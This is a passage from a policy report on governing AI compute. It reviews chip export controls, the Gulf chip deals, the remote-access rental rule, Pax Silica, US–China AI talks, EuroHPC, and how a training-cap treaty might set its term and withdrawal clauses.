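| Alignment of equipment controls, 2023 | Separate American, Dutch and Japanese rules; no published agreement | The three governments will refuse the same sales | In force, with differences |
| Tiered access framework, January 2025 | US regulation | Other countries need American chips enough to accept quotas and conditions | Dropped in May 2025, formally rescinded in November 2026 |
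| Gulf chip deals, May 2025 | Bilateral deals with largely unpublished terms, carried out through US export licences | Gulf companies will keep the technology from China in return for access | In force, with a new licence requirement around them |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Political declarations | The members fear dependence on a rival more than the cost of cooperation | Growing, with little yet to enforce |
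| EuroHPC, 2018 | EU regulation with a budget | European states cannot afford the best machines alone | Extended to AI in 2024 and 2026 |

### Equipment controls in three national laws

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The equipment controls could not work for long without allied cooperation, because the Dutch company ASML and several Japanese companies make machines that compete with American ones or have no American equivalent. American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it, so outsiders can judge it only by the national rules that followed. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them in September for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet.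 Neither country's rule mentions China by name.

The American, Japanese and Dutch governments never wanted quite the same thing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay that opposes the controls, describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants who were still resisting American demands over end uses and what their own citizens may do. Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers bought the equipment that was still legal, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from about a seventh in 2022 to more than a third in 2024. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used older immersion machines to make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei, an outcome the American rules were supposed to prevent.

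Washington dealt with the differences by claiming authority over foreign machines and then offering to give it up. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asserted control over some ASML machines with any American content, unless the exporting country controlled the same machine itself. A year later the Dutch government extended its own licensing requirements to two older ASML models, taking over decisions that Washington had been making. BIS's next rules, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), covered more foreign-made equipment but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries.

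This has kept the three sets of rules fairly close without a joint procedure for revising them, but the partners follow a standard they did not set. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would put more pressure on them. Chen explains in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that partners would have to align their equipment rules or risk American controls on their companies. Congress is presumably considering the bill because it does not think the rules are fully aligned.

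No Chinese chipmaker has bought an extreme-ultraviolet machine from ASML, but the alignment of export controls is only part of the reason, because the Dutch government has withheld the licence since 2019. Controls on immersion machines were aligned only after Chinese companies had built up a large stock.

### A framework that one government could drop in a day

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy American AI chips almost freely, countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none, and the rest were subject to quotas. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) gives the main quotas: a foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 H100s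 by 2027, and a trusted American company could have put up to 7 per cent of its computing base in any one country subject to quotas.

The framework assumed that countries in the middle tier would accept such terms because they had nowhere else to buy chips. Those countries had not agreed to the terms, and some distinctions between tiers were hard to defend. For example, the rule put Germany in the top tier and Poland in the middle one, although goods move freely between them. In May 2025, after protests from industry and American partners, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

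The replacement took eighteen months. The old rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, and until then companies did not know whether its clarifications of earlier guidance still applied. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes BIS as having discarded a working rule before it had a replacement.

A unilateral rule is easier to write and correct than an agreement. Washington could write the rule without negotiating, and could have corrected the German–Polish anomaly quickly. But no other government had a stake in keeping it. A party leaving a treaty normally has to give the others notice and explain why, which takes months. The countries in the middle tier had no such protection, and most welcomed the rule's end.

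### The Gulf deals

The Trump administration announced chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the same week that it dropped the tiers. Most of the terms remained unpublished. The first phase of the Saudi deal allowed the state-backed company Humain to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. Washington was reportedly considering letting the Emirati company G42 receive the equivalent of more than a million H100s by 2027.

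Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested ways for outsiders to judge such deals. If the main worry is that frontier AI development might leave the United States, tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on track for frontier-scale data centres. More than a million held by one company could make the world's largest training cluster. They would also look at whether buyers cut financial ties to Chinese companies, protect the data centres to a standard like that for American government contractors, and restrict what Chinese customers can train there remotely.

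In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. If a GB300 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the ratio Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy use for its predecessor, each company can buy up to about 87,500 H100-equivalents. This limit is near the top of the manageable range and less than a tenth of the reported figure for G42.

The deals rest on the assumption that a Gulf company values future chips more than whatever China might offer for the ones it already has. Licensing in batches helps keep that true because Washington can refuse the next shipment, even though it can't easily take back delivered chips. This leverage lasts as long as American chips are better than the alternatives.

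According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November 2026 rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to the UAE, except in transactions that involve only preapproved entities. Summaries by other law firms don't mention the UAE. If Holland & Knight are right, the deals now exempt only a few named companies from a stricter rule that covers the rest of the country.

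### Which chips China may buy

The United States has no agreement with China on chips, but its export policy determines how large the compute gap between the two countries would be at the start of any agreement. That policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | American policy on chips for China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans the A100 and H100; Nvidia designs slower versions for China |
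| October 2023 | Bans the slower versions; Nvidia designs the H20 |
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20 |
| July–August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 again, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that China may buy the H200, in return for 25 per cent |
| November 2026 | The H200 is still the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence |

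BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision therefore has the same TPP, which avoids some of the problems with earlier metrics. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368. National Law Review puts the H200 at 15,832, the same as the H100. Washington now licenses the H200, which has as much processing power as the chips it banned in 2022 and nearly seven times as much as the H20, which it stopped in April 2025.

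These reversals reflect two different aims. The bans were meant to limit China's computing power, while supporters of the sales argued that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will stay dependent on them and give Huawei less business. The sales can have that effect only if Chinese companies buy the chips, and most have not. Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke in November 2026 of "a paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips. Chinese authorities had also discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025. So far the policy has not kept H100-level performance out of China's reach or retained Chinese customers.

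### The rental gap

Export controls are based on the assumption that whoever holds a chip also uses it. That stopped being true when data centres in third countries began renting chips to Chinese companies.

In October 2023 BIS prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly say whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. BIS had said in earlier guidance on cloud computing that such a service fell outside the export rules. National Law Review recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. In one quarter of 2025, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Chen cites reports that at least $7.5 billion worth of the chips themselves reached China through companies linked to a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

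Megaspeed had advertised remote access on its website, and the Commerce Department had been investigating it since 2024. US officials had known about the gap for years but closed it only in November 2026, after the executive's ties to Nvidia's chief executive became a public scandal and embarrassed them. Reviews of the supercomputer limit had likewise come only after pressure from industry.

The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is equivalent to 758 H100s, according to National Law Review. Linked data centres count as one. A seller has to know its customers' customers, and if a data centre will not provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation. Data centres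 that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

At the speed per chip used in the first section, 758 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in 15 days and 10^25 in about five months. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough compute, without a licence under the new provision, to train a model that the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would ban for everyone. BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already covers any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the compute, so to stay outside that rule the developer would have to rent from a larger data centre with other customers. The threshold suits a policy of keeping China behind but would be far too high for a policy of stopping such training runs.

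The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, since a chip that never leaves the country has not been exported. Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate rentals. Congress has not passed it. If a court finds that BIS lacks this power, the gap could reopen.

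The administration was also divided. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to present its own work. Business Today reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick opposed a crackdown on chip smuggling that the President had recently ordered. A foreign government that wants to know how long the rule will last should watch which department is in charge of it.

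### Pax Silica

The United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica in December 2025. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the text, which refers to mutual prosperity, technological progress and economic security. The State Department said the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies" and denied wanting to isolate any country, according to VOA (2026).

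Pax Silica grew quickly. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after the summit in June 2026, where 35 economies also signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. He reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and that it oddly omits countries such as Canada and Mexico, but he still thinks it is the best-placed grouping of its kind. Countries can join easily because membership requires little, so the coalition's growth is weak evidence of what members would give up for each other.

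The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 adds commitments to strengthen safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of AI technologies that could give a military or intelligence advantage. The signatories also promise to protect the ports, energy supplies and networks that the supply chain needs, and to set up working groups on the chain's weak points. Less than five months earlier, Jacob Helberg had warned governments against approaching AI mainly through restriction. The members seem to have added protection to a coalition that began with investment, so the new purpose does not appear to be a sign of decay, though it can be in other agreements.

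Nine partners signed with the United States: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not, although The National listed the Netherlands as a member in June and Bean includes Taiwan. ASML and TSMC are therefore outside the declaration, which is meant to protect the supply chain. Both companies remain subject to national controls, so this won't lead to a surge of machines into China, but the new working groups lack the governments of two companies that nobody can replace.

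BIS released the remote-access rule on the same day that nine partners signed a declaration about shared security. Its new restrictions affect three of those partners and took effect four days later. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers will divert them to China. Recipients headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier reports monthly. Holland & Knight notes, besides the requirement for the UAE, that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule, whereas designers in Taiwan can.

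Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and discussing "trusted access" for Singaporean companies with the American authorities, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. The newspaper expects a two-tier market, in which local data centres need licences and those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. Chen sees the rule as evidence that Washington will increasingly act alone on chips, even when this harms its partners.

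In Washington's defence, Singapore was a major route for restricted chips, and a coalition that ignored this would protect very little. But a partner that faces the same licence requirement whether or not it signs has little reason to do more than sign. The working groups could change this if they agreed on a standard for tracking chips and Washington exempted the countries that met it from the licence requirement, as it did for equipment. Until something like that happens, the protection that the declaration describes will come mostly from American export rules.

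China's government objects to the coalition itself. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". These objections don't show whether the declaration will have any effect, since Beijing would object to an ineffective coalition too.

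### Whether controls undo themselves

One view is that export controls destroy the dependence they rely on. The Cairo Review argues that they have pushed Huawei to rebuild the entire chip supply chain inside China, cost American, European and Korean suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and provoked Chinese restrictions on rare earths. The opposing view is that China is slow to replace foreign suppliers and stays behind in the meantime, which matters a good deal if the next few years of AI development are the important ones.

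The models that DeepSeek released in late 2024 and early 2025, which opponents of the controls often cite, are weaker evidence than they appear. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, one of the slower versions that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits, and American companies could legally sell these to China until October 2023. V3 therefore shows that the first limits were badly drawn and that Chinese engineers are good at using limited hardware, but not that they can do without Nvidia.

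The low demand for H200s is better evidence of substitution, but it has several possible explanations. Chinese chips may be good enough. Beijing may want companies to buy them even though they are worse. Or Chinese companies may have preferred to rent newer Nvidia chips abroad, which they could do without a licence until November 2026. The remote-access rule will help distinguish between these explanations. If orders for H200s rise after the 90 days, domestic chips were not enough. If orders stay low and Chinese models keep pace, substitution has gone further than most American officials believe. If orders stay low and the models fall behind, China is accepting a temporary loss for the sake of independence.

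Direct evidence of progress also came in December 2025, when Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine. The machine generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would come later, even on the official schedule.

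For now the evidence of a gap is stronger, particularly in the number of chips. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That is about one per cent of the worldwide stock of 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI later counted, though a year's production is not strictly comparable with a stock. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He had less reason to say so than an American official would. Bessent claimed in November 2026 that China is "probably many years behind", but he belongs to the government that imposed the controls and gave no measurement.

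Chinese companies apparently can't buy chips as good as Nvidia's at home, and their actions are more persuasive evidence of this than anything people say. They rented Nvidia chips across Southeast Asia and, if the allegations about Megaspeed are true, someone found it worth smuggling billions of dollars' worth into China. The same evidence shows how much computing power Chinese companies obtained despite the controls, so the gap in what they could use was smaller than the gap in what they could own.

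The two views are compatible if they refer to different periods. Controls on chips immediately increase demand for Chinese substitutes, while controls on equipment limit how fast Chinese factories can meet that demand. The gap can therefore stay wide for several years and then close quickly once China makes its own machines. A coalition that expects this should put more effort into controlling equipment than finished chips. It should also avoid bans that it will reverse within months, as happened with the H20, because each ban discourages Chinese buyers from relying on American suppliers, and reversing it gives up the benefit.

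Substitution would also make a training cap harder to verify. If China had a separate supply chain, inspectors would have to work inside Chinese chip factories as well as foreign ones, and Beijing would have to agree. A supply coalition can thus create this problem for a later cap, even if it keeps China behind until then.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced trade and investment arrangements, a trade-war truce until 10 January 2027 and a commitment to communicate better about AI risks, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times). In September they also agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

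In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency mechanism for their governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents. It was not working by mid-November, and senior officials were still contacting each other directly, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides would also look for ways to share methods of testing advanced systems.

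The Shenzhen meeting added a pledge of more cooperation on AI and an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Earlier that week, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule. An obvious one was to resume the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since the ministry's suspension of that ban was due to end later in the month.

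None of this is a compute agreement. A government that agrees to notify its rival of accidents accepts no limit on its chips or training runs. It also doesn't have to admit inspectors, because it judges for itself what it knows and when to report it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents, but limited their missiles through a separate agreement in 1972.

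Notification may still help a later agreement. If the mechanism starts to work, each government will learn whether the other reports embarrassing news promptly, and a common method of testing models would help show whether a compute threshold had drifted. The meetings also count against the claim in the Cairo Review that export controls rule out cooperation on AI safety, since the two leaders promised such cooperation three days after the Commerce Department filed the remote-access rule. But a promise to talk commits the two governments to very little, and the dispute over chips could still stop them from agreeing to anything more.

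### EuroHPC, an arrangement that changed its purpose

European governments founded the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking in 2018 to buy supercomputers that few of them could afford alone. The EU put in €486 million, and the participating states were to match it. The machines were for scientific work such as climate models and drug research. A new founding regulation in July 2021 extended the venture to 2033 and raised the EU's contribution to as much as €3.1 billion for the budget period to 2027, which the states were again to match.

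EuroHPC's founders did not expect companies to need supercomputers to train language models. By late 2023 companies did need them, and European start-ups had trouble getting access to enough chips. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would let EuroHPC buy machines designed for AI, open them to start-ups and build "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with data, user training and technical help. The member states adopted it in June as Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732, and it took effect on 9 July, less than six months after the proposal.

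EuroHPC then chose the sites in three rounds:

- seven in December 2024, with €1.5 billion of national and EU money;
- six in March 2025, with about €485 million;
- six in October 2025, with more than €500 million.

By then the Commission wanted much larger "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and had announced a plan to raise €20 billion in public and private money for them. The plan required a second amendment, which the Commission proposed in July 2025 and the Council adopted in January 2026.

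The legal form made these changes fairly easy. The Council can amend the regulation by qualified majority after consulting the European Parliament, so no national parliament has to ratify anything and one unwilling state cannot block the rest. The politics helped as much, because most members stood to gain a machine or access to one and nobody had to give up a capability. A cap would be much harder to amend this way, because lowering a threshold takes something from at least one party.

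EuroHPC still does its original job of providing supercomputers to researchers who could not otherwise use anything comparable. Its largest machine, JUPITER, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. That is too few to compete with the leading AI companies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reported that a single xAI data centre already had around 200,000 H100s in May 2025. A gigafactory would come closer to that scale, but EuroHPC would have to buy its chips abroad, mostly from one American company.

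The change of purpose would also complicate a future cap on AI training. When EuroHPC bought computers for climate models, such a cap would barely have affected it. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, so European governments that have paid for one would have a new reason to oppose a cap at that level or ask for an exemption.

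## Choose the term and the rules for leaving

A compute agreement needs rules for when it ends and how one party can leave before then. Drafters have four basic options, and many treaties combine two or more of them.

| Choice | Willingness to join | Confidence that others will stay | Behaviour near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | High, because a government knows how long it is giving something up | High at first, lower towards the end | Everyone prepares to restart, and nobody has much reason to punish a late breach |
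| Fixed term with a vote on extension | High if each party can refuse, lower if a majority can bind it | Depends on the voting rule | The least satisfied party asks for concessions in return for its vote |
| Unlimited term without exit | Low, especially for a state that expects to grow stronger | High on paper, but an unhappy party can leave only by breaking the agreement | No rush before a deadline, but no fixed occasion to renegotiate either |
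| Withdrawal on notice | High | Guaranteed only for the length of the notice | Each notice starts a countdown like the end of a fixed term |

As a fixed term runs out, the parties are more tempted to prepare for its end than to cheat. A follower that needs six months to catch up gains little by secretly breaking the limits three months before they expire. But it can legally fill its declared data centres with chips and plan its first large training run for the day after expiry. Lennart Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects developers to prepare this way if they are confident that the parties won't renew. The limits might then also have to cover preparation, which would make them harder to enforce. He also expects interest groups to concentrate their efforts on the renewal date.

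### Why a limited term can make a promise more credible

Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that a longer commitment is often no more serious than a shorter one. If nobody can predict who will gain from an agreement, each party knows that the other may one day do badly enough to break it. Neither can therefore rely on a promise with no end date, but both can rely on a promise to keep the terms for a few years and then renegotiate.

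Her main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which divided exports among producing countries by quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers, whose capacity was growing quickly, wanted shares that could change. A limited term with renegotiation at the end suited both groups. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the first agreement to 30.8 per cent in the last. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably have refused to join without an end date, because it disliked cartels and only wanted to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War. Under a compute cap, a follower with a growing stock of chips would be in much the same position as the African producers.

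An unlimited term can be a sign that a treaty requires little. The UN convention against racial discrimination has no end date, unlike the coffee agreements, but Koremenos thinks it required less change from the United States.

She had set out the mechanism formally in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In that model, the parties don't know at first how an agreement will divide the gains between them. They learn this from experience and can then renegotiate. Outcomes also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, and this noise makes the division harder to learn.

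The effects of a compute cap would be hard to distinguish from other causes. Suppose Chinese models gain on American ones during the first three years. Officials in Washington may not be able to tell whether the cap helped China, or whether Chinese developers learned from American models and would have caught up anyway. Chip declarations and repeated model tests would help separate these causes, so the parties should have both before the first renegotiation.

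Limited terms and exit clauses are normal. For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series. She found that

- just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones have a finite term;
- 70 per cent of all the agreements have a withdrawal clause, as *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), a chapter of the same book, reports;
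- 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets a party set aside an obligation for a time without leaving;
- only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, have no limited term, no withdrawal clause and no escape clause.

Her coders also judged how uncertain the parties were about the consequences of cooperation. They counted uncertainty as high if shocks could substantially change the division of gains, or if nobody knew how the agreement would work in practice. Sixty per cent of the agreements met this standard, and a compute cap would meet it on both grounds. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) found that states choose finite terms more often when they are more uncertain or more averse to risk, and less often when such terms are more burdensome.

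These data show what states choose, not whether agreements with limited terms work better. Other research also complicates the link with uncertainty. *Tightening or Loosening?* (Biffi and Winkler, 2026) suggests that in trade agreements, governments under uncertainty favour stricter commitments over flexible ones. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing treaties and institutions also influence how long states make a new agreement last. A first compute cap would have few related institutions to support it, so evidence from fields like trade can't give a drafter much confidence.

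A limited term may also shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that negotiations took twice as long for agreements without one. Hard subjects may cause both long talks and unlimited terms, so the term might explain only part of the difference. Still, delay is a problem for a compute cap. If the talks take two years instead of one, then at a = 3 the compute needed for the capability that worried the parties falls by another two-thirds before anyone signs.

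### What easy exit costs

A right to leave changes how the parties behave while they stay. If the United States can leave on four months' notice, Chinese officials have little reason to disband a research team that took years to assemble, and American officials will reason the same way about China. Each government keeps whatever it would need if the other left, and the other may well mistake this for preparing for a breakout.

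*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* finds a related effect in an economic model. Uncertainty about future domestic politics leads governments in the model to cooperate, but it also means that one of them may later renege. The possibility of exit lowers the best level of cooperation for them from the start. For a compute cap, that could mean a higher threshold or lighter inspection.

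Learning can also end an agreement instead of improving it. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model two parties to an agreement that favours one of them, though neither knows which. Each joins if it is optimistic enough, learns more as disputes arise, and leaves once it is convinced enough that the agreement favours the other. Either party's exit ends the agreement. Such agreements usually end too soon or last too long. Clear precedents can shorten an agreement by showing the less favoured party that the terms favour the other.

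The parties in Koremenos's coffee example also learned who was gaining, but they had a set date for changing the terms. A compute agreement that produces good information about who benefits needs one too, or the information will mainly help the losing party decide to leave. Bowen and colleagues find that vaguer terms slow the learning and prolong the agreement, but a training cap needs a precise threshold so that inspectors can check it.

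The case for a withdrawal clause is that some states won't join without one. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes the theory that the clause insures a state against other states leaving and against changes in the world. A long notice period then limits opportunism, since no state can gain by leaving suddenly.

On balance, a cap should have a withdrawal clause. No court or police force could keep the United States or China in an agreement against its will, so if the clause were left out, an unhappy government would just leave without warning. With a clause, the drafters can control how much warning the other parties get and what inspectors may do before the withdrawal takes effect.

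### What applies when a treaty has no exit clause

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the default rules. The United States has never ratified it, but many of its rules are also customary law, which binds states that have not ratified the convention.

Article 54 allows a party to leave a treaty, or the parties to end it, as the treaty provides or at any time if all parties consent. If the treaty has no provision on ending or leaving, Article 56 forbids withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. Koremenos describes this as a presumption against withdrawal. A party with an implied right to withdraw must give at least 12 months' notice, twice the period in most of the American–Soviet arms treaties. Drafters who want a shorter period must write it into the treaty.

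The convention contains other ways out, including termination after a breach (Article 60) and impossibility of performance (Article 61), as the contents of the official British text list them (FCDO, 1980). The one that seems made for AI is Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. A party may use it to leave only if

- the circumstances that changed were an essential basis of the parties' consent;
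- the parties did not foresee the change;
- the change radically transforms the extent of what they still have to do.

A government also can't rely on a change caused by its own breach. Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the rule on changed circumstances as well established in customary law but usable only in exceptional cases.

Hungary tested how exceptional circumstances must be to justify ending a treaty. In 1977 it agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube. It stopped work in 1989, as its communist government was losing power, and declared the treaty terminated in 1992. Hungary and Slovakia then took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in September 1997 (*Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)*).

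Hungary cited four changes: the political transformation of the region, the project's declining economic value, better knowledge of the environment and new environmental law. The court replied that these developments had not been completely unforeseeable in 1977, and that the conditions Hungary described had not been an essential basis of consent. Hungary also argued that the project had become impossible, but the court answered that the treaty gave the parties the means to readjust it. The court concluded that Hungary had not been entitled to suspend and then abandon its part of the works, according to the United Nations' summary of the judgment (2003).

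### Whether progress in AI would count as a fundamental change

Faster algorithmic progress would almost certainly fail the test. Scher and colleagues discuss a threefold yearly gain in connection with their draft, and published estimates go up to sixtyfold. A government could argue that it foresaw a factor of 3 but not 1,000, but researchers have already published forecasts of jumps that large, and the court showed little sympathy for Hungary's argument that environmental knowledge had advanced.

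The third condition is just as hard to meet. In a 1973 fisheries case between Britain and Iceland, the court held that the change must make the obligation so much heavier that carrying it out becomes essentially different from what was first agreed. Better algorithms don't make a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP heavier, since developers can do more within the limit than before. The parties lose the benefit they hoped for, but that loss doesn't meet the test in Article 62.

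The rise of a new AI power would give a member a somewhat better claim. Finke thinks one likely case for Article 62 is that a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. A council of the United States and China is based on the assumption that they lead, so either could plausibly call its lead an essential basis of its consent. It could add that a duty to stand still means something quite different once an outsider is about to overtake it. But the Scher draft restricts chip sales to outsiders, which suggests that its drafters foresaw the danger.

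An annex listing the founding assumptions would help a government prove that those assumptions were an essential basis of its consent, but it would also prove that the parties had foreseen that the assumptions might fail. An adjustment clause, which lets the parties change the limits without a new ratification by every party, could further weaken that government's claim, as the means of readjustment did in Hungary's case. If the parties want the failure of an assumption to release them, they should say so in the withdrawal clause and specify what evidence would establish that failure.

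Litigation would in any case take too long. Eight years passed between Hungary's decision to stop work and the judgment. At a = 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls more than six-thousandfold in that time. The court could hear the case only because both governments had agreed in 1993 to take it there. Neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general, so in a dispute over a compute cap, they would mostly use Article 62 as an argument in diplomatic letters.

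### How states have used extension and exit clauses

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 originally had a 25-year term. *Networked Nonproliferation* explains that America's European allies insisted on this limit because they worried about how the treaty would affect their security and economies. They did not know whether a treaty that governed so much nuclear technology would leave them behind.

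Under the treaty's unusual extension rule, a conference had to choose after 25 years between an unlimited extension and one or more further fixed periods. Letting the treaty expire was not an option, and a majority of the parties could decide for all of them. In May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely, without a formal vote, because a majority clearly supported it. The parties did not need to ratify the extension because they had agreed to this procedure in the original treaty.

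In 1995, states without nuclear weapons also gave up the chance to offer a short extension and ask the nuclear powers for more disarmament before the next one. They got a stronger review process and a set of disarmament principles instead, but the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document. A country that agrees to make a compute cap permanent should therefore get what it wants from the others before the vote.

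The treaty also shows how a withdrawal clause can fail. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". North Korea gave notice in March 1993, began talks with the United States and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. According to Finke, it cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many parties still don't recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. North Korea nevertheless tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

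Two changes of wording would have removed most of the legal doubt. A party that suspends its withdrawal should have to begin a full new notice period if it changes its mind again. A party that leaves should remain responsible for breaches it committed as a member, and inspectors should have the right to finish any investigation they have begun. Neither rule would have stopped the North Korean programme, but a new notice period would have given the other parties three more months to work on a joint response.

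The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in a more orderly way. The 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union restricted defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice under a similar clause about extraordinary events. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He argued that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, and that relations with Moscow had changed since the Soviet collapse.

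Bush's main reason for leaving the ABM Treaty was the threat from third parties, not a Russian violation. A compute cap between the United States and China could end the same way if a third country approached the frontier. Russia called the American decision a mistake but did not dispute the right to leave. The day after the withdrawal took effect, it declared that it would no longer observe START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never come into force. A drafter should check which other agreements a partner might drop in response.

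A notice period can also outlast a government. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, a party must wait three years before it can give notice, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after that. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only in November 2020, the day after the election that he lost. His successor rejoined within months. When Trump returned to office in 2025, the three-year wait had passed, and he needed only one year. A ban on early withdrawal therefore protects an agreement only at the start, when it is probably most fragile.

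### Finke's five years and four months

Finke presented the most specific proposal for the term of a compute cap at a workshop in July 2026. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement capping training compute, and that some states outside it have much less, but not negligible, capacity to develop frontier AI. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw earlier, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

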